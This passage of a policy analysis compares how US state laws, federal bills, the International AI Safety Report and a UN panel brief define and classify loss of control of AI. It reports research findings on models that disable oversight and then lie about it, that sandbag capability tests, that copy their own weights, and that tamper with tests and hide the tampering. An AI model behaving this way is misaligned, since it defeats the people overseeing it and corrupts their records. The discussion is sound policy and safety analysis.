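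- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The statute thus lists loss of control separately, but catastrophic risk is the category that triggers its duties, and evading control is one way to meet that definition. The legislature's findings instead attribute catastrophic risks to "both malicious uses and malfunctions", with hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples, which is close to the vocabulary of the International AI Safety Report. Because findings create no duties, the definition determines how the law classifies loss of control.

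The statute defines neither "control" nor "evading". "Evading" suggests that the model does something, which leaves out passive loss of control, where people stop supervising. Some passive cases could still fall under the clause on autonomous crime, because that clause depends on whether anyone exercised meaningful oversight. A model that a malicious user has tricked into ignoring its developer's rules is arguably evading its developer's control while following its user's instructions. The word "or" suggests that evading either party's control is enough. On that reading, the evasion clause covers some ordinary misuse.

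### When a California developer must report

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury";
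- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them out without permission, if death or bodily injury results.

A loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person, a far lower threshold than the 50 people in the definition of catastrophic risk. Property damage does not count under the loss-of-control provision. A developer would probably have no duty to report a model that escaped its operators and caused 900 million dollars of damage without hurting or deceiving anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the loss-of-control incident as one that results in injury or "major property damage", which is broader than the enacted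 wording.

The line on deception is the only one that can apply before any harm occurs. It exempts only evaluations designed to provoke deception, so a developer whose model hid its actions during a test of its coding ability would still have to consider a report. The developer would then have to judge whether the episode had raised the risk of a catastrophe, applying the 50-person and billion-dollar thresholds.

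Every frontier developer must report, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to do so. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

### Showing harm and showing capability

Suppose a company is using its own coding model internally, and the model switches off the software that monitors it and copies itself to an outside server. Engineers find the copy two days later, and nobody is hurt. Under a rule based on capability, such as the EU Code's risk tiers, the episode is strong evidence because it shows the model can evade oversight and replicate. The copying would also start the Code's five-day reporting deadline.

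Under SB 53 the developer must also assess whether such behaviour could foreseeably lead, in one incident, to more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and whether the model would contribute materially. If either answer is no, the model poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense, even if the developer has little or no control over it. The developer also need not report the episode unless the model used deception.

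Drawing the line at deaths, injuries and dollars makes sense because courts and insurers already measure them, whereas few people would agree on when a company can no longer "reliably direct" a model. The threshold also excludes ordinary software faults, such as the Amazon outage of December 2025, unless the losses are enormous. The billion-dollar figure is close to where Apollo Research starts "Bounded" loss of control. Because the risk need only be foreseeable, developers must plan for it before anyone is hurt.

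The threshold weakens incident reporting the most. The legislature's findings describe reporting as a way for the state to respond if dangerous capabilities "emerge". Near misses are probably the best evidence that they are emerging, and most near misses injure nobody. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that accumulates through many small failures, so gradual loss of control falls almost entirely outside the category.

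In practice, the two kinds of rule are closer than their definitions. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to assess whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer therefore tests for capabilities, and the harm figures indicate which capabilities matter. As in the EU, the company chooses its own thresholds, but SB 53, unlike the Code, does not require one for loss of control in particular.

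SB 53 may be stronger than the Code on unreleased models. A developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must also send summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state, normally every three months.

The harm threshold is likely to stay the same for some time. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but this review does not have to cover the definition of "catastrophic risk".

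### New York and Illinois

Both states have an equivalent clause. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment replaced New York's own definition of harm with California's, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same casualty and damage figures, wording on evading control and four kinds of incident as California's law. It omits California's finding that paired loss of control with malfunctions.

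Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms that the incidents the law covers include loss of control causing death or injury, and deception by a model. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

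The states differ in how they enforce the shared definition.

| | Deadline for most incidents | Deadline runs from | Report goes to | Yearly outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York | 72 hours | Reasonable belief that one has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Reasonable belief that one has occurred | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Yes, from 2028 |

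The starting point matters here because a company may suspect that it has lost control of a model well before it can prove it. A "reasonable belief" standard gives the company less room to wait for proof. New York also allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations by large developers.

Illinois's main addition is an audit. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* before final passage, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer checks whether it has followed its published framework and met the law's disclosure rules. This audit would catch a company that ignored its own threshold for loss of control, but probably not one that set the threshold too high.

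### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on the day SB 53 became law, and it takes almost the opposite approach. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
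- alters operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

Only the last item mentions harm, so the list, taken literally, covers a chatbot that writes 300 words after a user asks for 200. A court might take "otherwise" to mean that all seven behaviours must harm humanity, but the text doesn't clearly support that reading. The bill separately defines "scheming behavior" as deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding capabilities. Both definitions include subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms.

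The bill's definitions serve a testing programme that the Department of Energy would have to set up within 90 days of enactment. Their breadth matters less than it would in a reporting law, since the bill does not require companies to report incidents. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. The department would run standardised and classified tests, including attacks by expert teams, to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term includes loss-of-control scenarios, scheming, threats to critical infrastructure and use of the system as a weapon by US adversaries.

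The developer would then receive a formal report on the risks, and the department would recommend ways of containing them. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. The programme would also develop options, including nationalisation, in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

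A developer that did not take part could not release its model, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it released the model anyway. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* therefore describes the bill as forcing developers to submit to testing before release. However, the bill sets no pass mark, so a company that cooperated fully could still sell its model after receiving an alarming report.

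So neither the developer nor the department would have to show that anyone might die. The department would estimate likelihoods, and under a definition this wide, a system is almost certain to break a rule at some point. The results would be useful to Congress only if the department reported the seven behaviours separately and added its own measure of severity.

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and the bill-tracking site Legisletter lists that referral as the latest action (*S. 2938*, 2025). In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on "their AI bill", presumably this one, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats won majorities in both chambers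 in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so any new version would start with Blumenthal's party in control.

MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, announced in October. The bill would make developers liable if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. It needs no category for loss of control because it treats the event as hacking and holds a company responsible.

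### The arguments on each side

The sponsors of the state laws mainly cite precaution and transparency. State senator Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. California's findings state that big developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough for the public to rely on them. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill instead responds to a lack of evidence. Its stated purpose is to base regulatory decisions on "empirical testing", which would give Congress data on loss of control before it chose a permanent rule.

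The technology industry has focused on the number of separate state rulebooks. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warned at a December 2026 panel that states could adopt conflicting requirements and different definitions, which would especially burden smaller firms. This is a weak objection to the clauses on control, because the three states use the same definition and none of the laws covers a company whose training stays below 10²⁶ operations. However, the deadlines and audits do differ, and a fourth state could change the wording.

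CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of reporting a loss of control.

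President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He has also argued that existing authorities are adequate, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. But the state clauses do not depend on an AI takeover, since 51 serious injuries in one incident would meet the threshold. Existing law might punish a company after an incident, but it is less clear whether it would require the company to disclose its risk assessments beforehand.

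The policy blog Chemical Facility Security News makes a different criticism of the Senate bill in its *Review* (2025). It argues that compulsory disclosure backed by penalties amounts to a regulatory scheme and is certain to grow into active regulation, and that the bill provides no new money. The prediction about growth is fair, but the sponsors are open about this aim, since the bill requires a plan for permanent oversight that covers licensing. The complaint about funding is harder to answer because the department would have 90 days to build a classified testing programme.

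### Federal attempts to override the state clauses

Federal statutes override conflicting state laws, a principle called preemption, but Congress has not passed one that displaces these clauses. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president cannot "eliminate" state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

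U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the bill most relevant to the clauses. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It copies the states' casualty and damage thresholds and their clause on evading control, but it would require companies to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if no one is hurt. The bill does not define the term, so companies would have to decide whether a coding agent's destructive mistake qualifies. Under the state laws, the injury requirement mostly settles that question.

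As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It is unclear whether the word "new" exempts the three existing state laws. If they were not exempt, developers would have to report more losses of control than they do under state law. But the bill's list of what a framework must contain omits California's provision on models that circumvent oversight during internal use. The largest developers would, however, face outside assessments that cover internal use.

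On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws. California's provision on internal use might then remain in force, depending on who decides which laws are more protective.

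## Grouped with malfunctions: the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and effects on society at large. The first two categories resemble those in the findings of California's SB 53. All three full texts of the report place loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary faults such as invented facts. The British government paper that preceded the series had no category for malfunctions and gave loss of control its own heading.

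### The British paper of October 2023

The UK government's *Frontier AI* was a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit and did not represent government policy. It opens with cross-cutting problems, such as missing safety standards and competition between developers. It then groups the risks as societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Societal harms cover a degraded information environment, disruption to jobs and bias. Misuse covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation.

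The part on loss of control describes people gradually handing over decisions to AI systems and AI systems seeking influence for themselves. These processes can combine, since a system that already controls a lot has less influence left to gain. An active loss of control would require a system that is both disposed to reduce human control and able to do so despite countermeasures. That disposition could come from a bad actor's instructions or from goals the developers did not intend.

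The evidence in 2023 was mostly about manipulation. Users of a companion chatbot built on GPT-3 quickly came to trust it. In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that had a built-in opinion, and their stated views later moved towards the model's. No system could copy itself and survive unaided on the internet, although agents could do some of the necessary tasks. The UK government recorded that many experts thought loss of control was very unlikely, some thought the subject distracted from present harms, and many others thought a permanent and catastrophic loss of control was a real possibility.

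The paper's loss-of-control section includes an ordinary fault, medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients, as an example of "misaligned" systems that organisations already rely on. This uses "misaligned" loosely, since a wrong diagnosis need not involve any conflicting goal. The paper also calls discrimination by a biased model "a kind of alignment problem", yet it covers bias under societal harms. Unintended behaviour appears under both headings because they are not consistently based on causes.

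The Bletchley summit also held a separate roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information. Her summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries*, describes the AI systems of 2023 as "relatively easily controlled", since they needed human prompting and generally failed at planning over time.

### From its own heading to a subheading

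*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition published in May 2024, introduced the new scheme. It sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and put loss of control under malfunctions. Four of the eight experts who had reviewed the British paper, including Bengio, also worked on the interim edition, so a change of personnel does not explain the move. It more likely happened because the new scheme had a heading for faults, which the old one lacked.

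| Document | Heading above loss of control | Entries beside it | Where gradual loss of control appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK discussion paper, October 2023 | None, since it is a main heading | Societal harms; misuse | Inside loss of control, as one of two processes |
| Interim edition, May 2024 | Malfunctions | Product functionality issues; bias | Inside loss of control, as a contributing factor |
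| First full edition, January 2025 | Malfunctions | Reliability issues; bias | Inside loss of control, named "passive" and then set aside |
| Second edition, February 2026 | Malfunctions | Reliability challenges | Partly in a chapter on human autonomy, under systemic risks |

Bengio's team also published shorter updates in late 2025, between the two full editions.

The 2026 report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and so dropped bias, environmental harm, privacy and copyright. Without bias, loss of control and ordinary unreliability are the only two kinds of malfunction left, which makes the pairing more conspicuous than it was in 2024.

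The definition of loss of control changed with each edition. In the interim edition, it meant that "society can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even once they are clearly causing harm. That wording probably excluded a case where one company lost control of an agent but a cloud provider could still cut it off. The 2025 edition replaced "society" with "anyone", dropped the mention of harm, and extended the definition from agents to any general-purpose AI system.

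The 2026 edition introduced the test of whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, but only in the chapter. The executive summary still uses the 2025 phrase "no clear path to regaining control", so its definition differs slightly from the chapter's.

### What evidence and disagreement each edition recorded

The interim edition had little experimental evidence to draw on. Its main empirical example was that language models tend to shift their stated views towards the user's, which earns them better feedback. It also covered mathematical models in which many idealised goal-seeking agents resist interference because it would stop them reaching their goals. In most of those models the agent's goal is chosen at random, whereas developers have considerable influence over what a real system learns to pursue. Bengio also pointed out that an irreversible loss of control need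 not be catastrophic, which later discussion tends to leave out. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

By January 2025 the team could cite tests of particular models. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) described an evaluation of o1 that OpenAI had commissioned. The evaluators found that o1 had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", or pursuing a goal by evading human oversight. In another study, people had too little time to judge an AI system's summaries of texts properly. Their feedback trained the system to write summaries that were more convincing and less true, some with fake quotations.

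The 2026 edition has much more evidence, nearly all of it from laboratories:

- Models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then gave false accounts of what they had done.
- Some models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions.
- OpenAI's o3 model, in its written reasoning during one test, raised the question of whether to underperform on purpose so that the company would release it.
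- One model, given the opportunity, copied what it took to be its own code and weights to new servers.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems showed these behaviours only in rudimentary forms, and usually failed in basic ways or were caught. Their review covers evidence published before December 2025, more than half a year before the July 2026 breach. The breach weakens the reassurance about laboratories because it reached another company's live systems. It does not contradict the broader conclusion that no system can yet cause a loss of control in the report's sense, because people regained control.

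In all three texts, some experts find loss of control implausible and others think it likely. In 2024, the experts between these groups saw a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because it was so severe, and in 2025 they saw a "modest-likelihood" one. The 2026 text merges this middle group with the experts who think loss of control likely, and says that some experts think it likely enough to merit attention. Neither later text describes the risk as "low-likelihood", though these changes may be only editorial.

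Earlier editions considered whether AI systems would be able to undermine control and whether they would use that ability. The 2026 edition adds a further cause, the environment in which people deploy them, especially how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. After the breach, according to Common Dreams, Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had "all three" come together in a real system. People choose the environment, so on this account even a clear malfunction has a human decision among its causes.

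### Where gradual loss of control went

Gradual loss of control has partly moved to another category. The British paper listed it as one of two main processes, while the interim edition listed it among the pressures that make loss of control more likely, as when companies automate decisions to save money. The 2025 International AI Safety Report described this passive kind briefly, then devoted the rest of the chapter to active loss of control, which researchers discuss more often.

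A footnote in the 2026 edition refers readers to the chapter on human autonomy, where similar scenarios are "partly discussed". This placement makes sense in a classification based on causes. If a hospital's managers stop questioning software that gives good advice, the software has not failed. Any harm comes from how widely and uncritically people use it, which fits the report's definition of systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment.

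The subject fits the category better than it fits its new location. The executive summary describes the autonomy chapter mainly in terms of individuals whose critical thinking weakens, who accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, or who grow lonelier while using companion apps. The British paper focused on institutions. It described an economy that depends on AI so heavily that restoring human control becomes steadily more expensive, and compared the difficulty of stopping this to climate change. The 2026 edition mentions how weaker skills might affect oversight in critical sectors, and its loss-of-control chapter covers the competitive pressure to deploy AI with fewer safeguards. Readers have to combine the two chapters to reconstruct the 2023 scenario.

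### The case for sorting by cause

The best argument for the report's scheme is that two questions are enough to classify almost any harm. The first is whether somebody used the AI system to do harm. If so, the harm is malicious use. If not, the second question is whether the system departed from what the people responsible for it intended. If it did, the harm is a malfunction; otherwise, it is a wider effect of many people using systems that work. Neither question requires a forecast or an agreed threshold of severity.

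Lists of dangerous outcomes tend to overlap. Under California's statute, a model that escapes its developer and then steals money could meet both the clause on crimes without human oversight and the clause on evading control. The two questions lead to a single answer, which depends on whether somebody told the model to steal. That answer also suggests who should act. Developers can limit misuse by refusing requests and screening users, and malfunctions by testing and monitoring their own systems. Wider effects such as job losses usually require government action.

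The scheme also has a diplomatic advantage, because the report's international contributors disagree about whether AI could ever escape human control. Those who doubt that this will happen can still agree that it would be a malfunction.

Loss of control fits the scheme less neatly than this suggests. A diagram in the 2025 edition divides it into a passive kind, an active kind that nobody intended, and an active kind that somebody designed or ordered. If the two questions were applied strictly, the passive kind would be a wider effect and the unintended active kind a malfunction. The deliberate kind would be malicious use, because a system that resists shutdown on its owner's instructions is doing what its owner wanted. Yet both full editions discuss deliberate loss of control in the malfunctions section.

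Deliberate loss of control also tests the claim that the scheme leaves no gap. Bengio cited a founding figure in modern machine learning who argued that "we should not resist succession" by AI. If someone acted on that view by ordering a capable system to ignore all later commands, the software would not be malfunctioning, and the person might sincerely believe they were doing good. This would count as malicious use only if "malicious" covers every deliberate act that exposes others to serious harm, which is a reasonable reading but not obvious from the heading.

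Loss of control is hard to place under malfunctions because it is a situation that can have several causes, while the other entries there are faults. The International AI Safety Report could have split the topic between three categories, but readers would then have had to piece it together themselves. Keeping most of it in one chapter was probably more useful, even though part of the chapter is under the wrong heading.

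### Accidents as failures of control

Safety engineering offers a separate reason for grouping loss of control with accidents. Barrett and colleagues apply a method from safety-critical industries called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. In its model of accidents, any system of people and machines must stay within limits called safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands and receives information about their effects. An accident happens when this arrangement no longer keeps the system within its limits, and in that sense every accident involves a loss of control.

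STPA has four steps. Applied to a coding agent like the one behind the Amazon outage, they might go as follows:

1. *Identify losses and hazards.* The loss is that customers cannot use a service for hours. The hazard, a state of the system that could lead to the loss, is that an agent can delete the live service without anyone's approval.
2. *Draw the control structure.* An engineer gives the agent instructions and permissions, the agent changes the service, and logs and alerts inform the engineer.
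3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* These are commands that would create the hazard if somebody gave them, left them out or mistimed them. The engineer might grant deletion rights that the task doesn't need, or stop the agent too late.
4. *Work out how each could happen.* The engineer might expect the agent to edit one file, or the alert might arrive after the deletion.

None of these steps requires a broken part. Older hazard analysis works best when engineers can trace an accident to a faulty component and the system's objectives are explicit and stable. AI systems often meet neither condition. Barrett and colleagues stress that each AI system in a larger arrangement may work exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. They also note that an AI system can be either the controller or the system being controlled. Their demonstration concerns an intelligence agency that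 uses AI agents to monitor chats.

This analysis supports the Safety Report's placement in one important respect. It works for both an accidental deletion and an agent that evades its monitors, so there is no obvious point at which an accident turns into something else. It is also consistent with the interim edition, where a lack of control is not harmful in itself but makes various harms more likely, as a hazard does in STPA.

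The method counts against this placement in two other ways. If every accident is a loss of control, then loss of control is the broad category and unreliable software is one type of it. This reverses the common view that loss of control is an extreme kind of malfunction, and it does not match the report's contents page, which lists loss of control and unreliable software side by side. And if accidents can happen when every part works as intended, "malfunction" is a misleading name for them.

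The method also has limits. Barrett and colleagues say that their framework does not address alignment, and they leave open whether it could apply to AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities. They analysed a simple control structure and have not yet fully addressed several agents working together, a central feature of the July breach. Safety engineering also does not settle where loss of control begins, because industries use the phrase so differently. The engineering argument is therefore a good reason to investigate accidents and losses of control with the same tools, but a weaker reason to put them under the same heading.

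### Errors and misaligned goals

The UN panel's brief of September 2026 contains the most serious objection to the grouping. According to Common Dreams, the panel separates two patterns of failure. In the first, a system that is not seeking a goal may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge, misunderstands the request or makes a random mistake. Developers can often reduce such failures by making the system more competent. In the second, a capable system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions. Better planning does not fix this and "can instead strengthen the unwanted behavior", because the system becomes better at pursuing the wrong objective.

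An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A company gives an AI system 100 programming jobs and accepts code that passes automated tests. The system makes honest mistakes in 30 jobs, and the tests catch them all. In ten other jobs, it tampers with the tests so that bad code passes. Human reviewers catch nine of these, so one piece of bad code gets through.

The company then buys a more capable system, which makes honest mistakes in only three jobs. It still cheats in ten, but it hides the tampering so well that reviewers catch only two. The number of faults in the company's records falls from 39 to five, while the number of unnoticed pieces of bad code rises from one to eight.

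The example supports the panel, but it assumes that the new system cheats as often as the old one. A more capable system might cheat less, because it can do more of the jobs honestly or because its developers have trained the habit out of it. If reviewers miss eight attempts in ten, developers would have to cut the rate of cheating by seven-eighths, to 1.25 jobs in 100, to bring the company back to one unnoticed piece of bad code. The strength of the objection therefore depends on evidence about both how much the rate of cheating changes and how much the rate of missed attempts changes.

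That evidence is mixed. Bengio reported that people find it harder to give reliable feedback as tasks become more complex, and that more capable systems are, at least in some settings, more likely to exploit mistakes in the feedback. But training with human feedback had greatly reduced some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive output, and AI tools were beginning to help people judge other systems' work. More varied training examples usually reduce systems' errors in unfamiliar situations, though a system that can tell when it is being watched may learn to behave well only then.

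The second edition is somewhat closer to the panel's view than the first. Bengio and colleagues found that new methods reduced behaviour that evades oversight but did not eliminate it. Penalising the behaviour could also teach a model to produce output that the monitor misses. The panel gives the July breach as an example of this.

The best reply is that, in a scheme based on causes, a malfunction is a departure from what the people responsible for a system intended, whether or not greater competence would fix it. A system with a misaligned goal fits that definition. Some engineering faults also get worse as equipment improves. If a pilot enters the wrong altitude, a more precise autopilot will hold that altitude more closely, even if the aircraft is heading for a mountain. The interim edition's chapter on malfunctions had already reported that systems may exploit flawed objectives more often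 as they become more capable, so Bengio's team knew about the pattern when it kept the grouping.

The total harm from simple errors does not always fall as a system becomes more competent. A more competent system makes fewer mistakes, but people tend to give it more access and check its work less, so each remaining mistake can do more damage. The Amazon agent was capable enough for its owners to let it work on a live service, and the damage depended on that access. The panel's contrast between simple errors and misalignment is therefore less sharp than the brief suggests.

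The panel's list of what went wrong in July is compatible with the engineering view. Common Dreams quotes the brief as listing failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, all of which an STPA analyst would look for. Panel member Qinghua Lu said aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have learned to manage high-risk systems, but warned that their practices may not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

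The objection shows that officials should not treat the malfunctions category as one quantity, though it does not show that loss of control belongs outside it. In the programming example, a regulator who tracked only recorded malfunctions would report an improvement of almost 90 per cent while the undetected harm grew eightfold. The Safety Report avoids this mistake because its two chapters propose different remedies. For unreliable systems, Bengio and colleagues suggest, for example, training on difficult inputs and connecting the model to a database of facts. For loss of control, they suggest monitoring a model's written reasoning, examining its internal workings, and building safeguards that hold up when the model tries to defeat them. A government that adopted the report's three headings without its chapters would need another way to distinguish errors from misaligned goals.

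## Treated as a security matter: the United States, the United Kingdom and the UN panel

The International AI Safety Report sorts risks by cause, while a security classification sorts them mainly by what they threaten, such as a country's people, economy or infrastructure, and by which officials should respond. A model that escapes its operators can therefore share a category with a terrorist who has a pathogen. The United States classified loss of control as a security risk in 2023 and dropped that classification fifteen months later. Britain has moved towards it unevenly since 2025. The UN's scientific panel, whose mandate excludes military AI, uses "security" in a wider sense.

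### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its strictest provisions concerned "dual-use foundation models". *Dual-use* is a term from export control for goods with both civilian and military uses. A model qualified if its developer had trained it on a broad range of data, if it had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and worked in many contexts, and if it could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order gave three examples:

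- making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Evasion of human control therefore ranked alongside weapons of mass destruction. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching its dangerous abilities. That rule makes particular sense for loss of control, since a model that can deceive its overseers may also be able to get around the safeguards.

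The clause on control is narrower than the official definitions that came later. It requires deception or obfuscation, so it would not cover a model that openly ignored a command to stop, or an agent that deleted a live service while trying to fix it, as Amazon's did. The word "permitting" also leaves unclear whether the model or a person does the evading. If a person uses the model to hide from the authorities, the clause describes misuse, as the other two examples do.

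The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for the sake of national defence. Biden could therefore demand information from AI companies without asking Congress for a new law. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start. Until it set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure California later adopted, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report:

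- their plans for training such models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the models' weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

The items on training and weights are about outsiders who might steal a model or tamper with it. Only the test results could reveal a model that evades its own developer. The order told NIST to write guidance for those tests. Until then, companies had to hand over any results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, which bears directly on loss of control. The list left out deception, which the order's own definition mentions, and companies that had run no tests had nothing to report.

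In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety tests. That September the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. In October Biden signed a national security memorandum that told the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST, to examine whether models could carry out malicious acts autonomously or automate the development of other dangerous models. The bureau had not finished its rule when Biden left office.

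President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and its definition and its instruction to collect reports lost their force. Three days later, another order told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The companies' reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the clause on control ever revealed anything. Relying on security powers also made the reporting duty easier to repeal. It rested on one president's use of an old statute, so the next president could end it with a signature, whereas ending California's reporting duty would take a vote of the legislature.

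### American federal documents since the repeal

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats control separately from national security. Its passage on the national security risks of frontier models lists cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive) and new security vulnerabilities, but not loss of control. Control appears in a passage on research, alongside interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and robustness (the ability to withstand attack). The problem described there is that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, so advanced AI is hard to use in defence and other fields "where lives are at stake".

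The plan thus presents poor control more as an obstacle to using AI than as a danger that AI poses. The remedies overlap, because methods that make a model more predictable help both military users and safety researchers. The plan recommended a research programme on interpretability and control under DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. It did not require companies to tell the government about models that evade oversight.

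In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control could not easily meet that standard in 2025, because nearly all the evidence for it came from laboratories. The centre would also look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in the AI systems of America's adversaries, so its stated concern with covert behaviour was mainly about what a rival state might have put into a model.

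By November 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press (2026). Writers most often discuss permanent loss of control in the context of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at every mental task. The new name may suggest a focus on that subject, but it does not establish what the centre tests.

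In September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. An earlier Associated Press report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. "Internal controls" is a corporate governance term for the checks a company runs on its own conduct, though a company could design them to catch a model that breaks out of its limits.

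That month Trump also wrote that the only control or guardrails AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Associated Press reports. This concerns who should hold authority over AI policy and leaves open what a president would do about a system its operators could not stop.

### Britain's security institute and its risk register

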